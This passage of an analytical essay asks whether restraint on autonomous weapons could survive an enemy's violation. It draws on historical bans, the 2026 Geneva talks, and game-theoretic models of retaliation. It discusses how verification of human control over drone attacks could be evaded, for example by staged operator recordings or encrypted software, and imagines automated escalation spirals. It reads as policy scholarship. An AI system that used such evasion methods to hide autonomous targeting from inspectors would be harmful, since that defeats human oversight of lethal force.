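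Rebecca Crootof's eight factors concern complete bans. A ban is more likely to succeed if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and less likely if the weapon has proven useful or is the only means of achieving some goal. The other four are a narrow and clear rule, earlier rules on the same weapon, public pressure, and the number and importance of the states that join. Crootof calls public pressure "far from decisive".

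Scharre and Lamberth combine these ideas into two questions. The first is whether states want the limit, given the weapon's military value and how horrible it seems. The second is whether they can make it work, which depends on a clear line, the ability to comply, some way of checking on others, and how many states must agree.

All three approaches predict that the submarine rule would fail, since submarines were uniquely useful and couldn't comply. They are less helpful about what happens after a violation. Anti-personnel mines were cheap, familiar and widely used, which should have made them hard to ban, yet most of the world banned them. Russia's neighbours left the ban when they felt threatened, and a weapon's fixed features don't explain that timing. Those features also don't explain why the same expanding bullets became normal for police and forbidden for armies. Scharre and Lamberth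 recognise that such outcomes often depend on which rules came first.

The lists agree most strongly about effectiveness. But a government decides based on the gain it expects, and that expectation may be badly wrong, as it was with gas in 1915. It can also change during a war. Gas became more attractive to General Marshall when American soldiers had to attack caves, and mines became more attractive to Ukraine when Russian infantry began to advance on foot.

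### Is it fear or opprobrium?

Scharre and Lamberth claim that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international condemnation, restrains armies "in the heat of war." Their later article, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), calls the taboo on nuclear weapons a rare exception and cites Morrow's finding on reciprocity in support.

The claim fits Germany's restraint in Normandy and Japan's decision to gas the Chinese but not the Western powers. Reprisals can also differ in kind from the violation. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

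But fear of retaliation has often failed to restrain armies. In 1915 and again in 1940, both sides knew that the other could retaliate, and restraint still failed. The United States relied on merchant ships to supply its forces in the Pacific, so it was vulnerable to the kind of submarine warfare it began in 1941. Japan did not respond by using its submarines against those ships, which gave the United States what Morrow calls a huge strategic advantage. Japan's restraint looks more like a choice about how best to use its submarines than a moral objection to attacking merchant ships.

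Armies have also held back weapons when they had little reason to fear retaliation, as Britain did with gas in July 1944 and most armies have done with expanding bullets.

Condemnation has worked when it came from a country with the power to act on it. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. The United States protested then and after another sinking, and in August Germany ordered its submarines not to sink passenger ships without warning. The United States was neutral, so Germany did not fear reprisal from an existing enemy, but it had reason to fear making a new one. When Germany abandoned restraint in 1917, the United States entered the war within three months. Similarly, Ukraine's reliance on Western governments may have helped restrain its use of mines before 2022.

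The claim is weakest in the cases that matter most here, where the enemy has already used the weapon and only fear of something worse can still restrain the victim. The choice between fear and opprobrium also leaves out armies that hold back because the weapon isn't worth using or because they aren't equipped to use it.

### The four weapons compared

The table rates how well the evidence supports each mechanism as an explanation for the abstention. Gas has two columns because the evidence differs so much between the two pairs of opponents. The ratings are judgements, and a mechanism rated weak may still have influenced some of the people involved.

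| | Gas: Germany and the Allies | Gas: Japan and the United States | Expanding bullets | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of defection | Small or disputed use | Large-scale use against an ally | Scattered use; many false reports | None proven | Use by states and groups outside the ban |
| Did restraint survive? | Barely tested | Yes | Yes, against small violations | Not tested | In Ukraine until 2022; five other states left the ban |
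| Fear of retaliation | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Stigma | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Entrenched convention | Weak | Weak | Strong | None | Weak |
| Low marginal utility | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Unconditional promise | None | None | None | Weak | Weak |

Low marginal utility is the only mechanism with at least moderate support in every column, and it best separates the survivals from the collapses. Stigma was present in several failures, since governments and the public had condemned both gas and the bombing of civilians before militaries used them. Fear of retaliation was present in the failures too. But in 1915, in 1940, and in both submarine campaigns, militaries did not believe they could do about as well without breaking the rule.

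The low-utility explanation can easily become circular. If we infer that a weapon seemed useful because an army used it, the explanation will fit every case. We can avoid this by relying on what officers wrote before the decision, such as the British staff's advice on gas in 1944. By that standard, at least two cases fit poorly. Ukraine apparently refrained from using mines before 2022 although they would probably have been useful, and Latvia left the mine ban although its commander had seen little value in mines.

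Low military utility alone also supports only modest restraint. Where using a weapon offered a larger gain, restraint lasted only when something else supported it, such as Roosevelt's opposition to gas or factories that made only jacketed bullets.

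## Whether autonomous weapons have a line that a state could keep

Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons can draw an argument by analogy from the historical cases:

1. Armed forces have sometimes gone on abstaining from a weapon after an enemy defected.
2. Fear of retaliation, stigma, entrenched convention, low marginal utility and unconditional promises help explain why.
3. Some of these would also influence governments deciding whether to use autonomous weapons.
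4. Restraint with autonomous weapons could therefore survive a defection too.

The conclusion is modest and so is its support, because the clearest cases of restraint surviving an adversary's defection are American restraint over gas in China, the jacketed rifle bullet, and Ukraine's handling of mines before 2022. The analogy also has a weak point, since autonomy is a way of operating a weapon rather than a type of weapon like gas, bullets, lasers or mines. The argument assumes that people can tell whether a weapon is being used. If two governments disagree about whether a drone is autonomous, they will also disagree about who has defected.

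### How much the machine decides

The usual test, whether a weapon selects and attacks targets on its own, also appears in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington research institute, points out. Existing weapons leave very different amounts to the operator:

| Weapon | What a person decides | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | The target and the moment of attack | How to stay stable in the air |
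| Drone that finishes its attack after losing the radio link | The target | How to follow and hit it |
| Automatic gun on a warship | When to switch it on, and whether to stop it | Which incoming missiles to shoot, and when |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The area and the type of target | Which radar to attack, and when |
| Drone that searches for soldiers or vehicles by camera | The area and the type of target | Which soldier or vehicle to attack, and when |

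Some autonomous weapons are decades old. The American Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect and fire at an incoming missile by itself, because the crew may have only seconds to react. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives at the source. Its operators don't know in advance which radar it will hit. States are unlikely to adopt a rule of "no autonomy", because it would require navies to switch off a defence they have long relied on.

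Drones that finish an attack alone are harder to classify. Suppose an operator locks the camera onto a truck, enemy jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the truck for the last few hundred metres. A person chose that target. But if the truck drives behind some trees, the drone may lock onto a different vehicle that comes out the other side. In that case, the software has selected the target.

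Specialists also have trouble applying one line consistently. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest with the V2U. Later in the same paper, CSIS writes that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Both statements can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something other than autonomous from start to finish.

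A rule of "no gas" avoids most of this trouble because a shell either contains gas or does not, and soldiers who breathe it usually know. By contrast, two drones can look identical when only one chooses its own targets, and a software update can turn one kind into the other. Scharre and Lamberth argue that "no AI" would be an even vaguer rule, comparable to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. They add that governments at the time restricted particular industrial products, including exploding bullets, without defining industry. A workable limit on autonomy would likewise have to single out a particular use.

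Governments have no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, thinks the American definitions need only an update. CSIS wants to extend them to command software that picks targets and assigns drones to attack them. That is logical, because if software chooses the target, no person has made the choice, even though the drone is following orders. But the wider definition would also cover programs on a headquarters computer, which an enemy is even less likely to see than a drone's software.

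### Four candidate lines

The ICRC recommended in 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other proposals would require human judgement over each attack, or keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would draw the same line between people and vehicles as the mine convention, and it would not cover missile defences or radar-hunting munitions. If a drone programmed to attack vehicles found a soldier on a motorcycle, its makers could say that it targets the motorcycle, though the point of the attack is plainly to kill the rider. Negotiators would have to settle that case in the definitions. Scharre and Lamberth observe that the mine treaty's complications are also in its definitions. The central case is still clear, because software that searches for human bodies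 has an obvious purpose. Scharre and Lamberth also expect early rules on a new technology to last longer if the rules concern a weapon's intended purpose, as the blinding-laser ban does, because technical details soon change.

Predictability is a matter of degree. Suppose a drone identified tanks correctly in 95 per cent of summer trials, and its army now wants to use it in snow. Nobody can say exactly how often it will be wrong there. No natural threshold separates acceptable from forbidden uncertainty, so two honest governments could test the same drone and disagree about whether it is predictable enough. The requirement makes more sense as a standard for each army's engineers, who already have good reason to care about it because a weapon that misidentifies tanks may attack their army's tanks.

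Human judgement over each attack is a less simple line than it sounds, because it depends on what the person does. If software proposes fifty targets and an officer approves them all in ten minutes, the officer has spent an average of twelve seconds on each. That satisfies a rule that requires only approval, but probably not one that requires real judgement. The second rule would need to specify how much time and information the officer must have, which would differ between a bridge that has stood for decades and a rocket launcher about to move. The enemy could not tell from the explosions alone whether the officer had exercised real judgement.

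The line on nuclear weapons is by far the clearest, because it concerns one momentous decision in a handful of countries. The hard case is warning software that wrongly reports incoming missiles, leaving a president five minutes to respond. The president still makes the decision, but bases it almost entirely on the software's report. In June 2026 a US Senate committee approved text that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the text did not bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Neither proposal would settle the case of the mistaken warning.

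Of the three lines that would affect ordinary battles, the ban on targeting people comes closest to past limits that worked. It forbids a recognisable kind of weapon outright, so an army doesn't have to judge in each attack whether it is complying. Requiring human judgement would cover more of what worries people about these weapons, but it has the same weakness as the old submarine rule, because crews would have to apply it during a fight.

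### What governments have promised so far

The United States has no ban on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a 2012 policy, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, operators must have adequate training and controls they can readily understand. The directive does not apply to mines.

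Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised defences against sudden attacks are exempt if they fire only at objects, so American policy already distinguishes between targeting people and targeting objects. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". At one point the official position was that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review, though Breaking Defense found the Pentagon's statements in early 2023 more ambiguous. Congress has since required the department to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

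American policy has been moving towards wider use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Annual review may keep the rules in step with the technology, but a limit that officials reopen every year has little chance of becoming an entrenched convention.

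Congress has moved partly in the other direction. The Senate committee's text would define human judgement more closely by requiring that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the system records how it selected targets. Liang notes that the text also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House committee's version would extend the directive to mission planning. That would cover some of the software that concerns CSIS.

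Early in 2026 a supplier, the AI company Anthropic, refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Liang calls the Pentagon's response unprecedented coercive action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to fully autonomous weapons in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not reliable enough to run them. A limit based on unreliability will no longer apply if the systems become reliable. In his June memorandum, Trump also told agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, which leaves suppliers less room to enforce limits the government rejects.

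The Pentagon is building an organisation around these weapons. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion, according to CSIS. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported the announcement of a command for autonomous warfare on 30 September. By 2 December its leaders had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Factories and training adapted to doing without expanding bullets, but they are now adapting to the use of autonomous weapons.

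Other governments use similar phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" for Britain and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for NATO. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but also needs a definition. Each government can decide for itself what "appropriate" means, so it would be hard to show that any of them had broken its promise.

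In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once they had started, that killed indiscriminately, and that changed their own behaviour by learning. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so keeping that ban would take little restraint.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

CCW talks on autonomous weapons had gone on for more than ten years when the 128 parties met for a review conference on 16 November 2026. In September, an expert group had agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to turn these elements into a draft protocol, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). The campaign group Stop Killer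 Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia used the CCW's consensus rule to hold up the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate shrank over the rest of the week:

| Stage | What the conference would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
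| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

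Under the final text, adopted on 21 November, the expert group will work through 2027 and 2028. States will decide only afterwards whether the result should be binding, the legal news site Jurist reports.

The states that wanted a treaty argued that existing laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. During the conference, the ICRC made a similar argument in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) and warned governments to preserve meaningful human control while they still could. Supporters see delay as harmful because armies already use AI to find targets and will be less willing to give it up once they depend on it.

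Russia answered that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate treaty. It was also among the states that opposed a specific mandate for a binding ban (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

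Russia is right that the general law applies. An army may not attack civilians with an autonomous drone any more than with a rifle. But a general duty does not set an obvious limit that enemies could both observe. The Hague delegates of 1899 preferred a rule about the bullet's jacket to a general one for a similar reason. The American preference for voluntary norms is easier to defend, since restraint has sometimes lasted without a treaty, but the case is weaker when the norms are as open to interpretation as "appropriate" judgement.

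Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls it non-committal and concludes that states wanting binding rules must now look elsewhere. The mandate keeps Russia and the United States in the talks and doesn't rule out a protocol. But it contains no prohibition, so states will have no agreed line to keep under the CCW for at least two more years.

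### Which kind of promise would last longer

A future agreement could let its members answer an enemy's autonomous weapons with their own, as the Geneva Protocol did with gas, or bind them regardless of what the enemy did, as the mine convention does. Russia and the United States would find the first kind easier to accept, but it would last only while each side believed the other was complying, and a state could easily be wrong about an enemy's software.

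Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each year that one side believes a false report that the other has cheated. If the first such mistake ends the agreement, the chance that it lasts ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, even if nobody cheats. If the yearly chance is only 2 per cent, the agreement has about an 82 per cent chance of lasting. These figures are invented to illustrate the risk. A state that promised to refrain from using gas as long as its enemy did could trust reports of cheating more than one that made the same promise about autonomous weapons, because doctors can examine a gassed soldier and establish what happened, while investigators may not be able to tell from a wreck whether a person chose the target.

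False reports don't release anyone from an unconditional promise, but a government that expects a war may still withdraw, as Finland and its neighbours did from the mine ban. Governments might leave a ban on autonomous weapons even sooner, because they would gain less by abstaining alone. A country that gives up mines at least spares its own farmers, whatever its enemy does, but drones that hunt soldiers would mostly fly over the front or enemy territory.

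Nuclear launch is different because a government that leaves the decision to humans protects itself from its own software's mistakes, even if its rival has automated everything. It could therefore promise to do so unconditionally while giving up little, unless it feared that a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order a reply.

For weapons that target people, an unconditional promise would probably last longer among the states that made it, but the countries with the most capable drones would be the least likely to join. Negotiators could try a compromise in which a member may respond in kind only after an independent body has confirmed the violation. Confirmation would filter out rumours, but it would also take time, as Thailand found with its complaint against Cambodia over mines. A government losing soldiers to autonomous drones every day would be unlikely to wait that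 long.

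## Whether fear of retaliation would restrain autonomous weapons

If Germany had used gas on the Normandy beaches, the Allies would soon have known what had hit their troops and who had fired it, and they were ready to retaliate with gas raids on German cities. Fear of retaliation restrains an adversary only if the victim can detect a violation, trace it to somebody's decision, and respond in a way the violator fears, and all three are harder with autonomous weapons.

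### Seeing the violation

Soldiers attacked by a drone can't tell whether a pilot was steering it. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) points out that autonomy may be a setting on a remotely operated weapon, so a crew could switch it on for a single flight. A UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers, and four years later Kallenborn could still only call this an allegation. The head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone that way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

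Investigators had better evidence after 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the wreckage had no antenna, which suggests that nobody was steering the drone at the end. The wreckage also contained a small Nvidia computer. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the Russians had not encrypted the object-recognition software, so investigators could read it.

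Had a ban existed, even this evidence might not have settled whether Russia had broken it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had sent the drone towards that petrol station, and that the software chose what to hit only in the final stretch of the flight. If Ukraine argued that a machine had selected the victims, Russia could reply that people had selected the target.

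We can use the repeated game over gas to see how much a low chance of discovery weakens deterrence. In that game, each side abstained if the chance δ that the war would last another month was at least (T − R)/(T − P), but this assumed that the enemy noticed a violation at once. Suppose instead that the enemy has only a probability d of discovering the cheating each month, and retaliates for the rest of the war once it does. The condition becomes

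δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + d(R − P)).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is the same 0.5 as before if discovery is certain. If the probability of discovery, d, is 0.1, the threshold rises to 2/2.2, or about 0.91. Fear of retaliation then restrains the two sides only if both expect a long war.

### Tracing it and answering it

In a war between two countries, it is usually obvious which side owned the drone that carried out an attack, but harder to know who decided on the attack. A large gas attack needed supplies from headquarters, whereas a drone crew may be able to change a setting on its own. A software fault could also cause a drone to attack people without anyone having decided that it should.

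Two armies may also approach a limit on autonomy at the same time, so that neither can tell which broke it first. Ukraine's stated policy keeps humans in control of final decisions, according to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025). But an analyst quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* says that Ukraine's Hornet drone can "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory. If a treaty had banned such drones, each army could have called its own a response to the other's.

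The harm from a reply in kind is uncertain too. Germany feared gas because millions of its civilians had no masks. Russian and Ukrainian soldiers already face huge numbers of remotely piloted drones, so a reply with autonomous drones would frighten their commanders only to the extent that those were worse. A more powerful weapon doesn't necessarily strengthen deterrence, because it also makes cheating more tempting. If T rises from 5 to 7 while P falls from 1 to −1 (and S is lower still), the original threshold is still 4/8, or 0.5.

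### Recording who gave the order

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI software.

Inspectors could ask to read a drone's control program, but armies would probably refuse, and could install a different version after the inspection anyway. Altmann therefore considers it practically impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, but around 40 countries already had such drones when he wrote, and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up.

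His alternative is to check afterwards that a person controlled each attack, an idea he first set out with the physicist Mark Gubrud in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). It would work like this:

1. A secure recorder at the control station stores what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the responsible commander. Another recorder on the drone stores the time and details of the attack.
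2. Software computes a hash of each recording. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the recording, and nobody can work backwards from it to the original.
3. The control station sends its code to the drone immediately. If the drone has stored that code with an earlier time stamp than its own, it had a radio link to the station during the attack.
4. An international organisation collects the codes at regular inspections. The armies keep the recordings.
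5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them. It can choose attacks at random or because they looked suspicious. It then computes the codes again and checks that they match.

A drone that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the control station beforehand.

Matching codes would show that nobody had edited a recording since the attack, but not that the scene was genuine or that the operator had thought about the target. An army could film someone pretending to choose a target that software had chosen. It could also leave an attack out of the system. Inspectors who found wreckage with no matching code would have reason to be suspicious, but the code might be missing because jamming had cut the drone's radio link. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study systematically how armies could cheat.

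In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that records, inspections and national intelligence together should be enough to deter violations. They assume that the risk of exposure would outweigh "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". That assumption is harder to defend now that both armies in Ukraine use drones with some ability to find their own targets.

The delay is also a problem. Altmann expects inspectors to wait months for the recordings, though probably not much more than a year. If cheating went undiscovered for twelve months, the condition in the repeated game would become δ¹² ≥ 0.5, meaning the war would need at least an even chance of lasting another year, rather than another month. Inspections would therefore do little to deter a government planning a short war.

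Governments have accepted intrusive checks when the stakes were high enough. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though weaker predecessors had missed secret facilities. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, concludes that the most durable systems arose when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating and had no other way to detect it. These conditions fit autonomous drones poorly, because one undetected attack rarely threatens a country's survival and an army can learn something from the wreckage.

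### Secure chips and captured drones

Another proposal is to build the checks into the drone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers tamper-resistant devices that could be integrated with military systems. A device that only verified compliance could report that a drone was following the agreed rules, but the drone's owner could stop the reporting and break the rules at any moment. The paper suggests that this arrangement might still be stable if both sides wanted verification and each could respond in kind when the other stopped reporting. A device that enforced the rules could prevent a forbidden attack, but the paper calls this idea "still quite speculative".

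Neither kind of device would help an inspector check drones that didn't contain one. An army that wanted to cheat could keep using ordinary computers like the Nvidia one in the Zaporizhzhia drone, which is not sold in Russia but is available through resale markets, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

Captured drones are therefore a more practical source of evidence, because investigators can examine them without the enemy's cooperation. Kallenborn explains that investigators may recover flight logs, images and software. If a drone has no way to receive commands, it probably operated by itself. Lacking a specialised AI chip suggests that a person probably controlled it. Having the chip is weak evidence of autonomy, since a drone may use it to follow a target that a person chose. An army can make this evidence harder to recover by encrypting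 the software or making the drone destroy itself.

Intelligence agencies might intercept orders to use the autonomous setting. Observers could also look for signs of autonomy in how drones behave, since a swarm that adapts to events faster than people could direct it is probably running by itself. However, drones following a programmed route can look coordinated without choosing any targets. A government will often have several clues but no proof, and it may have to decide whether to retaliate before investigators finish.

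### When one side makes a mistake

Even armies that intend to keep the rule will have accidents. Suppose countries A and B have both promised not to use drones that choose human targets, and each follows tit for tat, copying the other's last move. In the second month, a software fault causes one of A's drones to attack soldiers without permission:

| Month | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abstains | Abstains |
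| 2 | Violates by mistake | Abstains |
| 3 | Abstains | Retaliates |
| 4 | Retaliates | Abstains |
| 5 | Abstains | Retaliates |

Suppose countries A and B have a rule against using a weapon, and each abstains only if the other did the month before. In the second month, A breaks the rule by mistake. B retaliates in the third month, while A abstains because B had abstained in the second. A then treats B's retaliation as a new violation and retaliates the next month. Neither country wanted to break the rule, but they keep taking turns retaliating until another mistake interrupts the pattern. British and German bombing escalated in a similar way after lost German crews hit London in 1940.

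According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, if both sides copy each other's last move and occasionally make mistakes, their long-run average payoff approaches (R + P + S + T)/4, however rare the mistakes are. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, they average 2.25 a month instead of the 3 they would get by always cooperating. They would do as well by tossing a coin every month. Grim trigger is worse, because a single mistake leaves both sides with about 1 a month for the rest of the war.

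### Forgiving one violation in three

A country can end such a feud by letting some violations pass. But if it forgives too many, its enemy can profit by cheating. The game theorist Per Molander calculated in 1985 how generous a player can safely be. Under the strategy now called generous tit for tat, a country always abstains after its enemy has abstained, and forgives a violation with probability

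q = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

Cheating once brings an enemy an extra T − R, or 2. If the enemy then goes back to abstaining, it faces retaliation the next month with probability 1 − q, which would lower its payoff by R − S, or 3. It gains nothing on average from cheating as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − q), so q can be at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), or 1/3.

The expression (R − P)/(T − P) gives the corresponding limit on q, the chance of forgiveness, for an enemy that cheats every month. Such an enemy gets T = 5 when it is forgiven and P = 1 otherwise, an average of 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This average is no more than the R = 3 it would get by abstaining if q is at most 1/2.

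The formula takes the smaller limit, so a country should forgive one violation in three. If both countries do this, a single mistake leads on average to two retaliations before one of them forgives.

Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, describe a computer simulation with the same payoffs in which 100 strategies competed and successful ones spread. Constant cheating did best at first. A strategy close to strict tit for tat then made cheating unprofitable and displaced it, which allowed a strategy that forgave about a third of violations to take over.

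The result depends on the assumptions that the contest has no foreseeable end and that a payoff next year counts as much as one today. It also assumes that mistakes are rare, that each side sees every violation and reacts only to the other's last move, and that the enemy can't predict which violations will be forgiven.

The safe rate of forgiveness depends on these assumptions. It would fall from one in three to one in six if autonomous weapons raised T from 5 to 5.5. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* compares many computer tournaments and recommends more generosity when moves are subject to error, but less when the game may end at any time. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) adds that others can exploit forgiveness if cooperation isn't valuable enough. Autonomous weapons might both cause more accidents, which would call for more forgiveness,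 and increase the temptation to cheat, which would call for less.

No government would decide at random whether to retaliate after an attack, but it could overlook an isolated violation and respond only to a second in a row, a strategy called tit for two tats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tournament in which each move had a 10 per cent chance of being altered. Strict tit for tat came sixth of 21, behind tit for two tats and two versions of a program designed to estimate how its opponent reacted.

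A country that knows its drone malfunctioned can also help by saying so and accepting one act of retaliation without responding. But the other country has to believe it. Fujimoto and Benz worry that AI systems fail in ways that are hard to explain, so a government may be unable to explain an accident convincingly or credibly promise that it won't happen again.

### Replies within seconds

Finding out whether a violation was deliberate takes time. Reports of the Zaporizhzhia investigation appeared seven weeks after the attack, while an autonomous weapon can react in a fraction of a second. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that such a system may act after losing communications, faster than a commander can intervene, and alongside allied systems.

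Writers on inadvertent escalation, which neither side intends, think the danger is greatest when opposing systems react to each other. Suppose two navies send armed drone boats into the same strait during a crisis. One boat mistakes an opposing boat's sharp turn for an attack and fires, and the other side's boats immediately fire back. By the time either admiral reads a report, several boats have sunk and each navy has records that could lead it to think the other started it.

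*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this kind of spiral to the 2010 stock market flash crash. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines leaders who program automatic responses into their drones to show toughness. One border violation then sets off the next, and leaders who try to stop look weak. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the comparison with markets is limited because a navy can program its boats to retreat or wait when something unexpected happens, which a trading firm has less reason to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more cautiously that escalation could result from a mixture of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

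Reciprocity can survive machine-speed combat because shooting back and abandoning a rule are separate decisions. A ship under attack may have only seconds to defend itself, but its government can take weeks to decide whether to start using forbidden weapons, as long as permitted weapons can protect its forces in the meantime. A ban that exempted automatic guns used against incoming missiles and drones would therefore give governments more time to investigate. If only forbidden weapons could stop other forbidden weapons, governments would lose that time.

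Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels and how armed systems should signal that they are about to escalate. Other navies could watch a boat's behaviour without knowing its software. A boat that came too close would be breaking the rule whether a person or a program was steering it, so reciprocity could work much as it does between crewed ships. But other navies couldn't tell from a boat's distance whether a person or a program had chosen a target.

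### Other punishments, and the fear of accidents

Governments can also retaliate with something other than the same weapon. Germany restricted its submarine attacks in 1915 because it feared war with the United States, rather than attacks by American submarines. Kallenborn expects other countries to punish violations of a ban on autonomous weapons with economic or diplomatic sanctions. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a more aggressive proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would sabotage a rival's AI projects if that rival tried to dominate the field.

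Such punishments could hurt a violator much more than a few extra drones at the front would, but they don't make the violation any easier to prove. Sanctions usually need several governments to act together, so the victim must also convince its allies that the violation happened. A country already under heavy sanctions also has less to lose from new ones. Sabotage needs fewer partners, but a government that sabotaged a rival because of a false report could start the conflict it was trying to prevent.

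Some limits may hold without the threat of punishment. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov decided it was a false alarm, and investigators later found that satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Both superpowers would have suffered terribly if he had trusted the computer. Fujimoto and Benz therefore suggest that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in control of their weapons, even if it doesn't trust those humans.

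Nuclear command offers the best argument that a limit on AI could survive without reciprocity. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably couldn't observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command, so fear of retaliation could do little to enforce them. But every nuclear power has its own reason to avoid an accidental war, whatever its rivals do. Several countries have given assurances about such restrictions, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses less confidence in all of them. It also warns that faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which could tempt them to delegate the launch decision to AI.

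Commanders fear accidents much less with ordinary battlefield drones. A general who is losing ground may accept that his drones will sometimes attack the wrong people, including his own troops, just as armies have long accepted that some artillery shells fall short. Outside a crisis between nuclear powers, such a mistake is unlikely to destroy his country.

### Where reciprocity could still work

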